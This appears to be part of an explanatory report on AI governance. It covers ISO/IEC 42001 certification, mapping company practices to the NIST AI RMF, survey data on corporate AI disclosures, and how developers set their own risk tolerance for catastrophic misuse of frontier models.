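Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors read the policy, the risk assessment and the vendor's internal audit reports to see whether the system is documented and ready for a fuller check. The statement of applicability is among the first documents they read, according to CertPro's *ISO 42001 Controls List*.

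In Stage 2, the auditors look for evidence that the vendor does what its documents describe. They might pick three of last year's releases and ask for the risk assessment, test report and approval for each, then ask an engineer who ran one of the tests to explain how she did it. The vendor must have run its management system long enough to produce these records. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* explains that the certificate applies to the management system, not to a model or product, and that the auditors see a sample of the evidence. They could easily miss that a fourth release has no test report.

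The auditors record any nonconformities. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the vendor has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, an acceptable plan for correction is enough. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

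A certificate typically lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which is narrower than the first one, and the vendor needs a new certification audit at the end of the period. The certifier can also carry out a special audit between these visits, and can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The added rules cover auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest and the calculation of audit time, and they come with a template for the certificate. ISO (2025) says they are needed because auditors must have specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and transparency. An auditor with long experience of password policies, for example, may not know how to recognise a good test of a language model.

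These rules appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so auditors issued the earliest certificates without them. Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, reports that the UK Accreditation Service did not accredit its first certifier for the standard, the British Standards Institution, until January 2026.

### Who holds a certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, issued the certificate. Anthropic called it "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks.

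The announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system". Anthropic's support site lists the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API that other companies' software uses to access its models. That article directs users of the consumer plans to a different one. The certificate may still cover the consumer products, but a customer would want to check. The public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), names the standard but gives no scope.

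Other companies have been more specific:

- IBM holds a certificate for the management system of its Granite language models.
- Microsoft's covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.
- Salesforce names Agentforce, its Einstein platform and Slack AI.
- Red Hat names OpenShift AI.
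- Oracle refers to its cloud infrastructure, platform and software products. Its certifier was also Schellman.

Bologa adds that Amazon Web Services and Google hold certificates for parts of their AI operations.

It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified. Bologa counts it among the certified companies, and StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a third-party tracker, recorded an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June 2026. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists security and privacy audits for eight enterprise products and doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" ISO 42001, which a company can say without being audited. Until OpenAI publishes a certificate that states its scope,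 it seems best to treat the claim of certification as unconfirmed.

The scope of Microsoft's certificate includes the OpenAI models it offers through Azure. A customer can therefore learn something from the certificate about how Microsoft manages its service, but little about how OpenAI trained or tested the models.

Similar caution applies to a certified vendor's customers. Oracle writes that customers "inherit key elements" of its management system, such as its methods for assessing risk. These may well be useful, but the retail chain would still have to test a certified vendor's tool on its own applicants, because the vendor's auditors never saw those applicants.

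### A certified developer releases a dangerous model

Suppose a developer holds a certificate that covers the development of its language models and their sale through an API. In March, the auditors find nothing wrong on their yearly visit. In June, the developer releases a new model. By August, outside researchers have shown that the model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus.

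In March the auditors would have looked at files from earlier releases to check that the developer had followed its own method for assessing risks, considered the effects on society, and implemented the controls in its statement of applicability. They would also have looked for evidence that the people who ran the tests were competent, that someone with the authority to do so had approved each release, and that managers had dealt with the problems internal auditors found.

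The auditors would not have asked a model how to make a virus, and the new model may not have been finished at the time of the audit. They might have asked why the developer chose a particular biology test, but they would not have run a harder one to see whether the result differed. They also would not have decided how much added risk of an epidemic is acceptable, since the standard leaves that to the developer.

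Whether the certificate was wrong depends on why the developer released the model. If the developer ran a good test, saw the dangerous ability, judged the risk acceptable under its own criteria and recorded the decision, it may have met every requirement, in which case the certificate was correct. Many people would find the decision appalling, but their objection would be to the developer's criteria rather than the audit.

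Perhaps instead the developer's procedure required a biology test and the team skipped it to meet a launch date. That is a nonconformity, but the certificate could still have been accurate in March. The certifier could hold a special audit and suspend the certificate. If the team had been skipping tests for a year and the auditors missed it in the files they sampled, the certificate would have been wrong.

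A developer that never listed biological misuse as a risk is harder to judge. Its documents could be consistent, because the statement of applicability has to cover only the risks the developer identified. But an auditor who understood frontier models should have noticed the omission, since OpenAI's public policy has a threshold for this risk. This certificate seems wrong too, and the competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 should make such mistakes rarer.

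If the developer released the model only through a consumer app outside the certificate's scope, the certificate never applied to the release, and few members of the public would know that.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is some evidence that the developer follows its procedures, which makes its published test results a little more believable. It is very weak evidence that any one model is safe. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) makes the same point about ISO standards in general and contrasts them with the airworthiness certificates that aviation regulators issue. It proposes scoring each deployment of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, and allowing the deployment only if every score reaches a threshold for that jurisdiction and field. The formula needs work because it defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity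 of harm, so, as written, a more dangerous system would pass that part of the test more easily. Regulators would also have to choose the thresholds, a decision that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company.

A developer could make its certificate more informative, without a new certification scheme, by adopting the capability thresholds in its frontier safety framework as the risk criteria for its management system. Auditors could then check whether it had run the promised tests and applied the promised safeguards, and a launch that ignored a threshold would be a nonconformity. Anthropic presents its certificate as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its announcement doesn't claim that Schellman audited the company against that policy. Even if a certifier did audit a developer against its thresholds, the developer could loosen them before the next visit, as long as it followed its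 own procedure for making changes.

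## How companies map their practices onto a framework and report the result

Auditors can't certify a company against the AI RMF, so a company that follows it needs another way to convince customers, investors and regulators. It can, for example, produce a mapping, a table that matches its practices to the framework's items. The company can then make an alignment claim, which is a statement that its practices follow the framework. Readers often can't tell from the wording whether the claim is based on months of work or an afternoon's.

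### How to make a mapping

NIST doesn't prescribe a procedure for this, but a careful company would go through roughly five steps:

1. List the practices. The company asks the people who do the work, because a written policy may describe something that stopped last year.
2. Match each practice to one or more subcategories, using the full wording of the subcategory and not only its topic.
3. Attach evidence to each match, with a date and the name of whoever keeps it. A testing policy shows that the company meant to run a test, while a test report shows that it ran one.
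4. Mark the gaps. Some subcategories will have no matching practice, and others will have one that covers only part of the wording.
5. Set a target. The company decides which gaps to close, by when, and who will do it.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If a company starts from its own practices, every row of its table will be full, because it only wrote rows for things it does. To find the gaps, it also has to go through the framework one subcategory at a time and check what practices it has for each.

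The first four steps produce something close to what NIST calls a Current Profile, and the fifth produces a Target Profile. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lets each organisation decide which gaps between the two profiles matter most. It adds that comparing the profiles helps an organisation estimate the staff and money it will need, which is probably the most practical reason for a safety team to do the exercise.

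### A developer with four practices

Suppose a language model developer has an incident team, reviews its suppliers, tests its models for weapons knowledge before each release, and requires a committee to approve releases. It matches these four practices to six of the framework's subcategories.

| Practice | Subcategory | What the subcategory calls for | Evidence | Gap the developer marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
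| Incident team | GOVERN 4.3 | Practices that enable testing, the identification of incidents and information sharing | The team's charter and rota | None |
| Incident team | MANAGE 4.3 | A documented process for handling incidents and errors, and communication with the people affected | The incident log | The team notifies only paying customers |
| Weapons-knowledge test | MEASURE 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, and a demonstration that the system is safe, within the risk tolerance and able to fail safely | The test report | None |
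| Supplier review | GOVERN 6.1 | Policies on risks from third parties, including infringement of their rights | The review policy | None |
| Supplier review | MANAGE 3.1 | Regular monitoring of risks and benefits from third-party resources, with documented controls | Completed reviews | The developer reviews suppliers only when it signs a contract |
| Release committee | MANAGE 1.1 | A decision on whether the system achieves its purposes and whether to proceed | The committee's minutes | None |

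The developer still has 66 subcategories to consider, but the exercise has already revealed two gaps. The incident team would not contact a member of the public harmed by the developer's model, and a data supplier could change its methods after signing a contract without anyone noticing.

The row for the weapons-knowledge test is much less informative, because a customer can learn from it only that the developer has a test. If the test had 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, a model that answered 30 correctly and a model that answered 180 correctly would produce the same row. The row would also be the same whether the committee had agreed to stop the release at 100 correct answers or at 190, or nobody had discussed a number.

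Some of this is the developer's fault, because it matched the test to MEASURE 2.6 by topic. Besides an evaluation, the subcategory requires the developer to demonstrate that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that the system can fail safely, particularly when someone pushes it beyond the limits of its knowledge. The safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and how fast the developer responds to failures. A score on 200 questions meets only the evaluation requirement, so the developer was wrong to write "None" in the last column.

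A strict mapping to MEASURE 2.6 would need a written risk tolerance (MAP 1.5), an estimate of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and a comparison of the two. The developer couldn't honestly fill in the MEASURE 2.6 row of the mapping without having decided how much risk was too much. This is a merit of MEASURE 2.6, and it means that critics go too far if they claim that any test satisfies the framework.

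But each developer still sets its own tolerance. Suppose two developers have equally good safeguards and models that both answer 150 questions correctly, but one had decided to stop at 100 and the other at 190. Under the strict reading, the first has to record a breach, while the second has a complete row. Someone comparing their tables would conclude that the second developer was managing risk better, although the models are equally dangerous and the first developer is more cautious.

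The release committee's row has a different weakness. MANAGE 1.1 calls for a determination of whether the system achieves its intended purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Minutes recording either an approval or a refusal would fill the row. A chemistry assistant that is very good at chemistry achieves its purpose, even on questions that raise safety concerns.

The table also has no place to show whether the weapons-knowledge test and the committee's decision are connected. The most important fact about the test is whether a bad result would have changed that decision. The developer could run an excellent test and hold a serious meeting without ever showing the committee the test report, and both rows would still be filled in. A capability threshold makes this connection through its "if-then" structure. Splitting the company's work into separate rows makes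 a mapping easy to read, but it separates the "if" from the "then".

The developer could fix most of this by adding three columns for the result, the limit it had set beforehand, and what it did in response. The weapons row might then read "150 of 200; limit of 120, set in January; release delayed until new safeguards passed a second test". The developer wouldn't have to publish the questions, which could help someone with bad intentions. If it thought even the score was too revealing, it could publish only whether the model exceeded the limit and let an outside expert see the rest in confidence.

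### Mapping one framework to another

Companies usually deal with more than one framework. A developer might use the AI RMF at home, need ISO/IEC 42001 for a customer in Germany and answer a questionnaire based on a Singaporean framework. A crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another, is meant to let the developer reuse its work. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen of these tables from governments, industry groups and others, covering frameworks from Singapore, South Korea and Japan as well as several ISO standards.

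NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, the Singaporean testing framework, in October 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a user meet the criteria of the other. However, NIST warns that including a crosswalk in its list of crosswalks doesn't imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

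Microsoft's crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST hosts, shows why this caution is justified. It pairs each AI RMF subcategory with items from the final draft of the ISO standard. For MEASURE 2.6, the safety subcategory, it lists event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. Only the risk assessment has much to do with whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the table doesn't mark it as more important than the other items. A developer with good event logs could therefore cite them as evidence for MEASURE 2.6 without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

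Other pairings are just as loose. GOVERN 6.2 calls for a contingency process in case a high-risk third-party system fails. The table pairs it with ISO guidance on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers, but a company could follow both without having any plan for such a failure. MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory under which the retail chain tested its screening tool for bias, is paired with two items on assessing impacts, but an impact assessment can describe unfairness in general terms without measuring it.

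The table also contains clear mistakes. It labels the same ISO item "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and it lists GOVERN 5.2 twice with different counterparts. NIST staff review crosswalks before listing them, but the requirement is that crosswalks accurately reflect the AI RMF, and the wrong labels are on the ISO side. The table is still a decent index for someone who knows a passage in one document and wants the nearest one in the other, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a company that meets one framework has met the other.

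### How strong an alignment claim is

A company's claim to "align with the AI RMF" can mean several things, which the table ranks from weakest to strongest by how much an outsider can check.

| Kind of claim | What the company offers | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Named | A sentence that mentions the framework | Almost nothing |
| Used as chapter order | A report with a part for each of the framework's functions | Which subjects the company chose to write about |
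| Mapped item by item | A table of practices and subcategories | Which subcategories have no practice |
| Self-assessed with evidence | The same table with documents, results and gaps | Whether the evidence supports each entry |
| Audited from outside | A report by independent assessors, with its scope and method | Who looked, at what, and what they found |

The ranking applies to the claims, not the companies. A small firm that mentions the AI RMF once on its website may test its models more carefully than a large one with a 200-row table. The scope of a claim also matters, as it does for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

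OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001. This wording commits the company to very little, and readers have no way to find out which parts of the standard influenced the approach.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Reports of 2024 and 2025 use Govern, Map, Measure and Manage to organise their account of how the company builds AI systems. Google's Responsible AI Progress Report of February 2025 also follows the four functions. This is better than a bare mention of the framework because the company has to write something about each function, which would be awkward under Measure if it did no measurement at all. But the company can still describe only its most favourable tests under Measure and leave out the other subcategories, and a reader won't know whether it skipped them, failed them or lacked the space to report them.

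In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary way for companies to report on how they apply the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part.

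An evasive or missing answer in these submissions is easier to spot than a missing paragraph in a company's own report, because every company gets the same questions. The submissions therefore fall somewhere between a report that follows a framework's chapter order and one that maps practices to it item by item, although the items come from the G7 code and not from NIST. They are still the companies' own accounts, and a developer can fully and truthfully describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities without including a result.

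The financial industry's version of the AI RMF is a good model for evidence-based self-assessment because it describes the evidence that would show a bank had implemented each of the framework's 230 controls. A bank may well not publish its completed assessment, in which case it would help the bank's supervisors but not the public.

A company can hire an outside expert to audit its files against the AI RMF, but there are no agreed rules for such an audit. The company and its assessor would have to decide which subcategories to include, how many files to sample and what counts as a failure. ISO and its certifiers have at least partly settled these questions for ISO/IEC 42001. The AI RMF also doesn't require outside assessors. MEASURE 1.3 calls for internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors, so a company can satisfy it with its own staff.

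A thorough assessor would notice that the test report from the developer with four practices doesn't cover all of MEASURE 2.6. But the assessor, like a certifier, would have to accept a very generous risk tolerance if the developer had stayed within it.

### What companies disclose

Most companies don't claim to follow a named framework. The largest body of data on this comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO run. Their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, from software to real estate. Few of them build AI models. The sample is meant to represent large employers around the world, with extra weight for sectors where AI poses more risk to workers and human rights.

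The researchers collected public documents such as annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on responsible AI. A language model read these and filled in a survey for each company, answering only where a document contained explicit evidence. Where the documents were vague, the researchers recorded "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct and add to their entries.

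The main finding is that 13% of the companies claim to follow some AI governance framework, while 43.7% report having an AI strategy. Among those that name a framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, 12% the NIST AI RMF and 10% the ISO/IEC standards on AI. Another 43.6% cite something outside the survey's list of standard frameworks, in many cases an approach of their own. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some companies cite several.)

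Thirteen per cent of the 2,972 companies is about 386, and 12% of those is about 46, so fewer than one company in 50 publicly cites the AI RMF. The most common answer, the EU AI Act, is a law rather than a voluntary framework. Mentioning a legal obligation in an annual report is quite different from choosing to adopt NIST's subcategories. Nearly half the companies that cite the Act operate outside the EU, but many may still sell there, and the Act applies to providers that do.

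One page of the report gives 28.7% as the share of companies that follow a framework, which can't be right for the whole sample. According to the same page, nearly nine in ten companies name no framework. The share is 34.4% in communication services, 26.6% in information technology, 24.1% in finance and below 15% in most other sectors. The 28.7% is probably a copying error, because the same figure appears later in the report for something else. The UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a notice of the report's launch, rounds the share of companies that follow a framework to one in ten.

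The data also show that companies are more forthcoming about who is in charge than about what they do:

| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any assessment of AI's impacts | 28% |
| A way to trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
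| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Most of the items near the top belong to the AI RMF's Govern function. The register of models does too, as GOVERN 1.6, but it takes more work to produce than a strategy because someone has to find out which models the company uses. Even among the 836 companies that report an impact assessment, only 28.7% also report a policy on human oversight. The rest may identify possible harms without deciding who should intervene.

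The survey measures what companies disclose, so it does not show that 97.3% of large companies have no list of their models. A company has little reason to announce an internal register, whereas annual reports normally describe board committees. Some of the gap between strategy and controls must come from this difference in what companies are used to publishing. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge the point about board structures, though they base some of their headline conclusions about weak governance on a lack of disclosure.

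Companies worth at least $50 billion are nearly twice as likely as those worth under $2 billion to have an AI strategy, and 16.4% of the large companies report an independent resource for AI ethics, compared with 6% of the small ones. Larger companies have more people to do this work and to write about it, and the survey can't separate these effects.

### Asking better questions

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) suggests what else investors could ask for if companies publish mostly strategy and structure. The draft, from a non-profit whose partners include technology companies and civil-society groups, explains how to use existing reporting standards for AI and does not propose a new one. Its four parts come from those standards: governance; strategy; the management of impacts, risks and opportunities; and metrics and targets.

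The central idea is that companies should report only material information, meaning information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. Partnership on AI writes that long descriptions of internal structures are unlikely to be material. Leaving them out would remove much of what companies now publish under Govern.

The draft suggests that companies disclose which frameworks they use to assess risk, such as the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. That alone would produce more claims that only name a framework. The draft also includes questions that such claims can't answer, about what thresholds trigger board attention, executive action or public disclosure, and about who conducts audits and how often. Possible metrics include safety measures, incident reports and audit results.

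The threshold question is especially useful for the developer in the example. A company could answer it with a score on the weapons-knowledge test above which the matter goes to the board. That isn't quite a capability threshold, because the board could still approve the release, but it would provide the missing connection between the test and the committee. A company could also answer that "significant" risks go to the board, which wouldn't tell the reader what test result would send a matter there. Partnership on AI doesn't require numbers, partly because it regards metrics for AI risk as immature and many of the risks as unsuited to numerical measurement.

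The draft also lists civil society and workers as the primary audience for voluntary AI reports, and rates these reports as of only limited use to regulators and insurers. Model and system cards, in which developers describe a particular model and its test results, are primarily for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. Someone looking for a model's results on a weapons-knowledge test should therefore check its system card before the company's responsible AI report. A mapping could help by linking each row to the relevant card, which would take the company almost no effort.

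### Is mapping worth the trouble?

The most basic argument for mapping is that it gives buyers and suppliers, such as the retail chain and the vendor of its screening tool, a shared vocabulary. NIST notes that a third-party supplier's risk tolerance may not match that of the organisation deploying its system, and a common list can at least help them discover the mismatch.

Mapping also reveals gaps in a company's practices, as it did for the incident team and the supplier review. A safety team can point to an empty row in the table when it asks for funding. This works best inside the company, since few companies will want to publish their empty rows, and a table that leaves them out can make the company's practices look better than they are.

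The third benefit is less duplication. A company that faces four frameworks can keep one file of evidence and match it to all of them, so it can run and document a bias test once instead of writing it up four times. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO recommend this, and warn that parallel processes lead to overlapping controls, inconsistent definitions and higher costs. This approach works as long as the company collects evidence for the most demanding version of each requirement. If it collects evidence for the weakest version and relies on a crosswalk for the rest, it ends up matching evidence to requirements that the evidence doesn't meet, such as event logs to a safety requirement.

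Critics say mapping rewards paperwork. A row is full when there is a document to put in it, so a team under pressure will write documents. A policy on supplier risk takes an afternoon to write, while a good study of whether a model helps novices make weapons may take months, but each fills one row. If managers count the full rows and report that the company has "achieved 68 of 72 subcategories", the study looks like a bad use of staff. NIST warns that the actions in the Core aren't a checklist, but managers can still use them as one.

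Defenders reply, fairly, that outsiders can't check anything without written records. If the developer had never written a test report, nobody could ask what the score was. Without a list, a busy company might also neither write the policy nor run the study, and would be less likely to notice the omission.

This reply is right about evidence but doesn't address the worry about effort. The disclosure data are consistent with that worry, since companies disclose strategies and committees far more often than registers and oversight policies. But the data would look much the same if companies were doing the work without publishing it. Comparing companies' mappings with the quality of their tests would settle the matter.

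This criticism matters more for some rows of the mapping than for others. For supplier reviews and incident teams, an outsider mostly wants to know whether the process is well run, and a document is reasonable evidence of that. For the weapons-knowledge test, the process is only a means of finding out how dangerous the model is. A mapping that only cites the test report omits that finding, so a customer who receives one should ask for the score, the limit and the date the developer set the limit.

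## Risk tolerance and who sets it

A developer's limit on a weapons-knowledge test depends on its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST writes that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so organisations that use it set their own. The retail chain chose a five-point limit for its screening tool, and a bad choice would have denied some suitable applicants a job. A frontier model developer can also choose its own limit, even when the possible harm is an epidemic.

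### What NIST asks an organisation to decide

NIST says an organisation should first follow any existing limits from the law, its sector or its profession. Where none exist, the organisation should "define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST doesn't explain what makes a tolerance reasonable. An organisation needs a risk tolerance before it can use the AI RMF to manage its risks and document the process, because working through the framework's subcategories won't produce one.

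Some subcategories then depend on that tolerance. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents how much risk it will accept. The subcategory requires nothing else, so a sentence such as "we accept moderate risk" would arguably be enough. Under GOVERN 1.3, the organisation uses its tolerance to decide how much risk management it needs. A company with a high tolerance can therefore release more dangerous models and also justify looking less hard for danger.

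Within an organisation, senior people set the risk tolerance. GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, and NIST says that "governing authorities", normally the board in a company, can determine the policies that direct risk tolerance. NIST also wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy a system, and it lists advocacy groups and affected communities among those who can "designate boundaries for AI operation". But under GOVERN 5.1, the closest subcategory, the organisation collects outsiders' feedback and decides what priority to give it, and the AI RMF gives communities no way to make a company respect the boundaries they designate.

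For catastrophes that haven't happened yet, even NIST's instruction to stop when "catastrophic risks are present" amounts to telling an organisation to stop when the risk is higher than it is willing to accept. A risk can be present for years before anything happens, and NIST doesn't explain how to recognise it. The phrase can't cover every chance of catastrophe, since NIST warns in the same section that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. It must refer to a chance above some level, and the only level available is the one the organisation chose for itself.

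### Two developers and one model

Suppose two developers hold rights to the same model, plan to sell it to the same kinds of customers with the same safeguards, and have the same test results from a shared testing team. Both estimate a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that the model will contribute to a disaster killing 10,000 people. The lenient developer tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and the strict developer tolerates 1 in 1,000,000.

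| Subcategory | Lenient developer's file | Strict developer's file |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5, risk tolerance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| MAP 5.1, likelihood and magnitude of impacts | 1 in 100,000; 10,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000; 10,000 deaths |
| MEASURE 2.6, residual risk against tolerance | Within tolerance | Above tolerance |
| MANAGE 1.1, whether to proceed | Release | Do not release |
| GOVERN 2.3, executive responsibility | Chief executive's signature | Chief executive's signature |

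The estimate is one-hundredth of the lenient developer's limit and ten times the strict developer's. Each developer has documented its tolerance, compared the estimate with it honestly and acted on the result. An assessor who checked their files against the AI RMF would find no fault with either, although only the lenient developer exposes the public to the model.

The assessor might object that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths isn't a "reasonable" tolerance. At that limit, the lenient developer could release a model that causes an average of ten deaths a year, compared with 0.1 for its current model and 0.01 at the strict developer's limit. Many people would agree, but the assessor would need a standard of reasonableness from another source, because NIST doesn't supply one.

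Real developers rarely have such precise estimates, which makes the difference harder to notice. If both developers used words instead of numbers, each might describe the chance of disaster as "low". The lenient developer would record that a low risk was acceptable, the strict developer would record that it wasn't, and a reader couldn't tell that their limits differed by a factor of a thousand.

The total risk also grows with the number of developers releasing models. Suppose ten developers each release a model exactly at the lenient limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 100 in a year and nearly 10% over a decade. Each developer would still be within its own tolerance, and none of them would be responsible for adding up the risks.

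### Should NIST have set a limit?

The simplest defence of NIST's choice is that acceptable risk is, in NIST's words, "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". This is plainly true across the range of systems that the AI RMF covers. A risk limit that suits video compression software would be unsuitable for software that controls a ventilator.

This is a good argument against a single limit for everything, but it doesn't rule out limits altogether, because NIST could set different ones for different contexts in its profiles. Context also can't explain the disagreement between the lenient and strict developers, who have the same model, customers and safeguards. NIST writes that tolerances may vary because of "organizational priorities and resource considerations", but these are facts about the company. A firm that is short of money has a reason to run fewer tests, but its lack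 of money doesn't give the people its model could harm a reason to accept more danger. The context of use may not matter much for the worst harms, since an epidemic, for example, would spread beyond the sector where it began.

A stronger defence is that NIST has no authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable, because it isn't a regulator and its guidance is voluntary. That decision requires weighing some people's lives against other people's benefits, so it seems right to leave it to legislatures and the regulators they appoint. NIST is consistent about this and tells organisations to follow any limits those bodies have set.

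If no legislature or regulator has set a risk limit, the company sets its own. The company has no better claim than NIST to speak for the public, and it makes money from the release. NIST could recommend a limit without enforcing it, as it does with everything else in the AI RMF. Defenders of leaving the limit out might reply that a number from NIST would soon be used in contracts and court cases, making it less voluntary than it looked, and that strict companies might relax their limits to match it. These are reasonable worries about a recommended number, but they don't show that companies should choose their own.

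Saparning also applies his comparison with aircraft certification to the AI RMF. He argues that an organisation can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. In aviation, a manufacturer that thinks its new airliner is safe enough still needs the regulator to agree. He also cites the capital requirements that financial regulators impose on banks. Both examples show that a society can take decisions about acceptable risk away from the companies that profit from them.

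The comparison is less fair as a criticism of NIST, because aviation regulators have legal powers that NIST lacks. They also have a long record of how aircraft and their parts fail. General-purpose models have no comparable record for the disasters that matter most, and customers may use them in ways their developers never considered. A regulator with the power to certify such models would still have to work out what to test.

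The remaining defence is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce a limit. NIST reports a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. It adds that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, and that people can game or oversimplify the measurements.

The testing team might reach its estimate of 1 in 100,000 by multiplying four numbers. It expects ten groups a year to try to make a pathogen with the model's help, and gives each group a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the safeguards. A group that gets past them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the laboratory work, and the pathogen then has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster. The team can test the safeguards, but the other three inputs are mostly guesses. If each of the four could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1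 in 1,200 to 1 in 8 million. The strict developer's limit is well inside this range, so the developer can't tell whether the model exceeds it.

But if a risk estimate is too unreliable to compare with a public limit, it is also too unreliable to compare with the limit the company has set itself and documented under MAP 1.5. Poor measurement is not a reason to release a model either. NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low.

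NIST accepts that, until people work out how to specify risk tolerances for AI, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings. It doesn't say which settings, but catastrophic misuse of frontier models seems a good candidate. A developer that cites the AI RMF as evidence that it has this risk under control may be relying on the framework in the kind of setting NIST had doubts about.

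### The people who bear the risk

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk, which makes most sense when the organisation itself would suffer the harm. A company that keeps its savings in volatile shares bears any losses, so its tolerance deserves some respect. However, NIST also writes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". If the lenient developer's model contributes to a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the company may lose its reputation and everything it owns, but the victims lose far more, and most of them will not have known about the company's risk tolerance.

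Even a completely rational company with accurate risk estimates would probably set higher risk limits than the public would, at least if it considered only its own interests. A company can't lose more than it has, so in a large enough disaster its own losses stop growing while the public's continue. It also receives revenue from releasing a model, which most of the people at risk do not share.

Companies impose small risks on strangers all the time, and asking everyone's permission would be impractical. A haulage firm doesn't consult every pedestrian before it sends out a lorry, but it doesn't choose its own speed limit either. The analogy supports letting developers take some risks with other people's lives, within limits that somebody else has set.

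Leaving risk tolerance open is fairly easy to defend for a screening tool or a customer-service chatbot, because employment and consumer law already set some of the limits and the harms are usually small enough to correct. It is much harder to defend for catastrophic risks from frontier models. The best argument for it is that NIST lacks the authority to set a limit, but that is a reason to give the job to a body that has the authority.

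### The Generative AI Profile and the Berkeley profile

NIST went somewhat further in its Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1. Several of the seven actions it suggests under the AI RMF's GOVERN 1.3 subcategory resemble parts of a frontier safety framework. The profile suggests that, before developing a highly capable model, organisations establish a test plan and a response policy for offensive cyber capabilities and for capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (GV-1.3-003). It also suggests that they set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and review them as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment (GV-1.3-002), and that they plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007).

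A developer that took all of these actions would have a test, a threshold and a planned response, which make up most of an "if-then" commitment. But it would still choose the threshold itself. The lenient developer could write an excellent plan to halt at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and its current model would never trigger it.

The profile also encourages organisations to reconsider their tolerance (GV-1.3-006). The AI RMF's examples of unacceptable risk end with catastrophic risks that "are present", but the profile's corresponding example is that "large-scale risks could occur". Read literally, the newer wording would cover almost any capable model, so a developer still needs some idea of how likely the harm has to be. NIST makes a more useful change by listing immature safety cultures and unknown long-term performance among the reasons to re-evaluate a tolerance, which gives a developer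 that doesn't understand its model well a reason to lower its limit. Under GV-1.3-004, the developer also asks stakeholder communities which uses are unacceptable, though it decides whom to ask.

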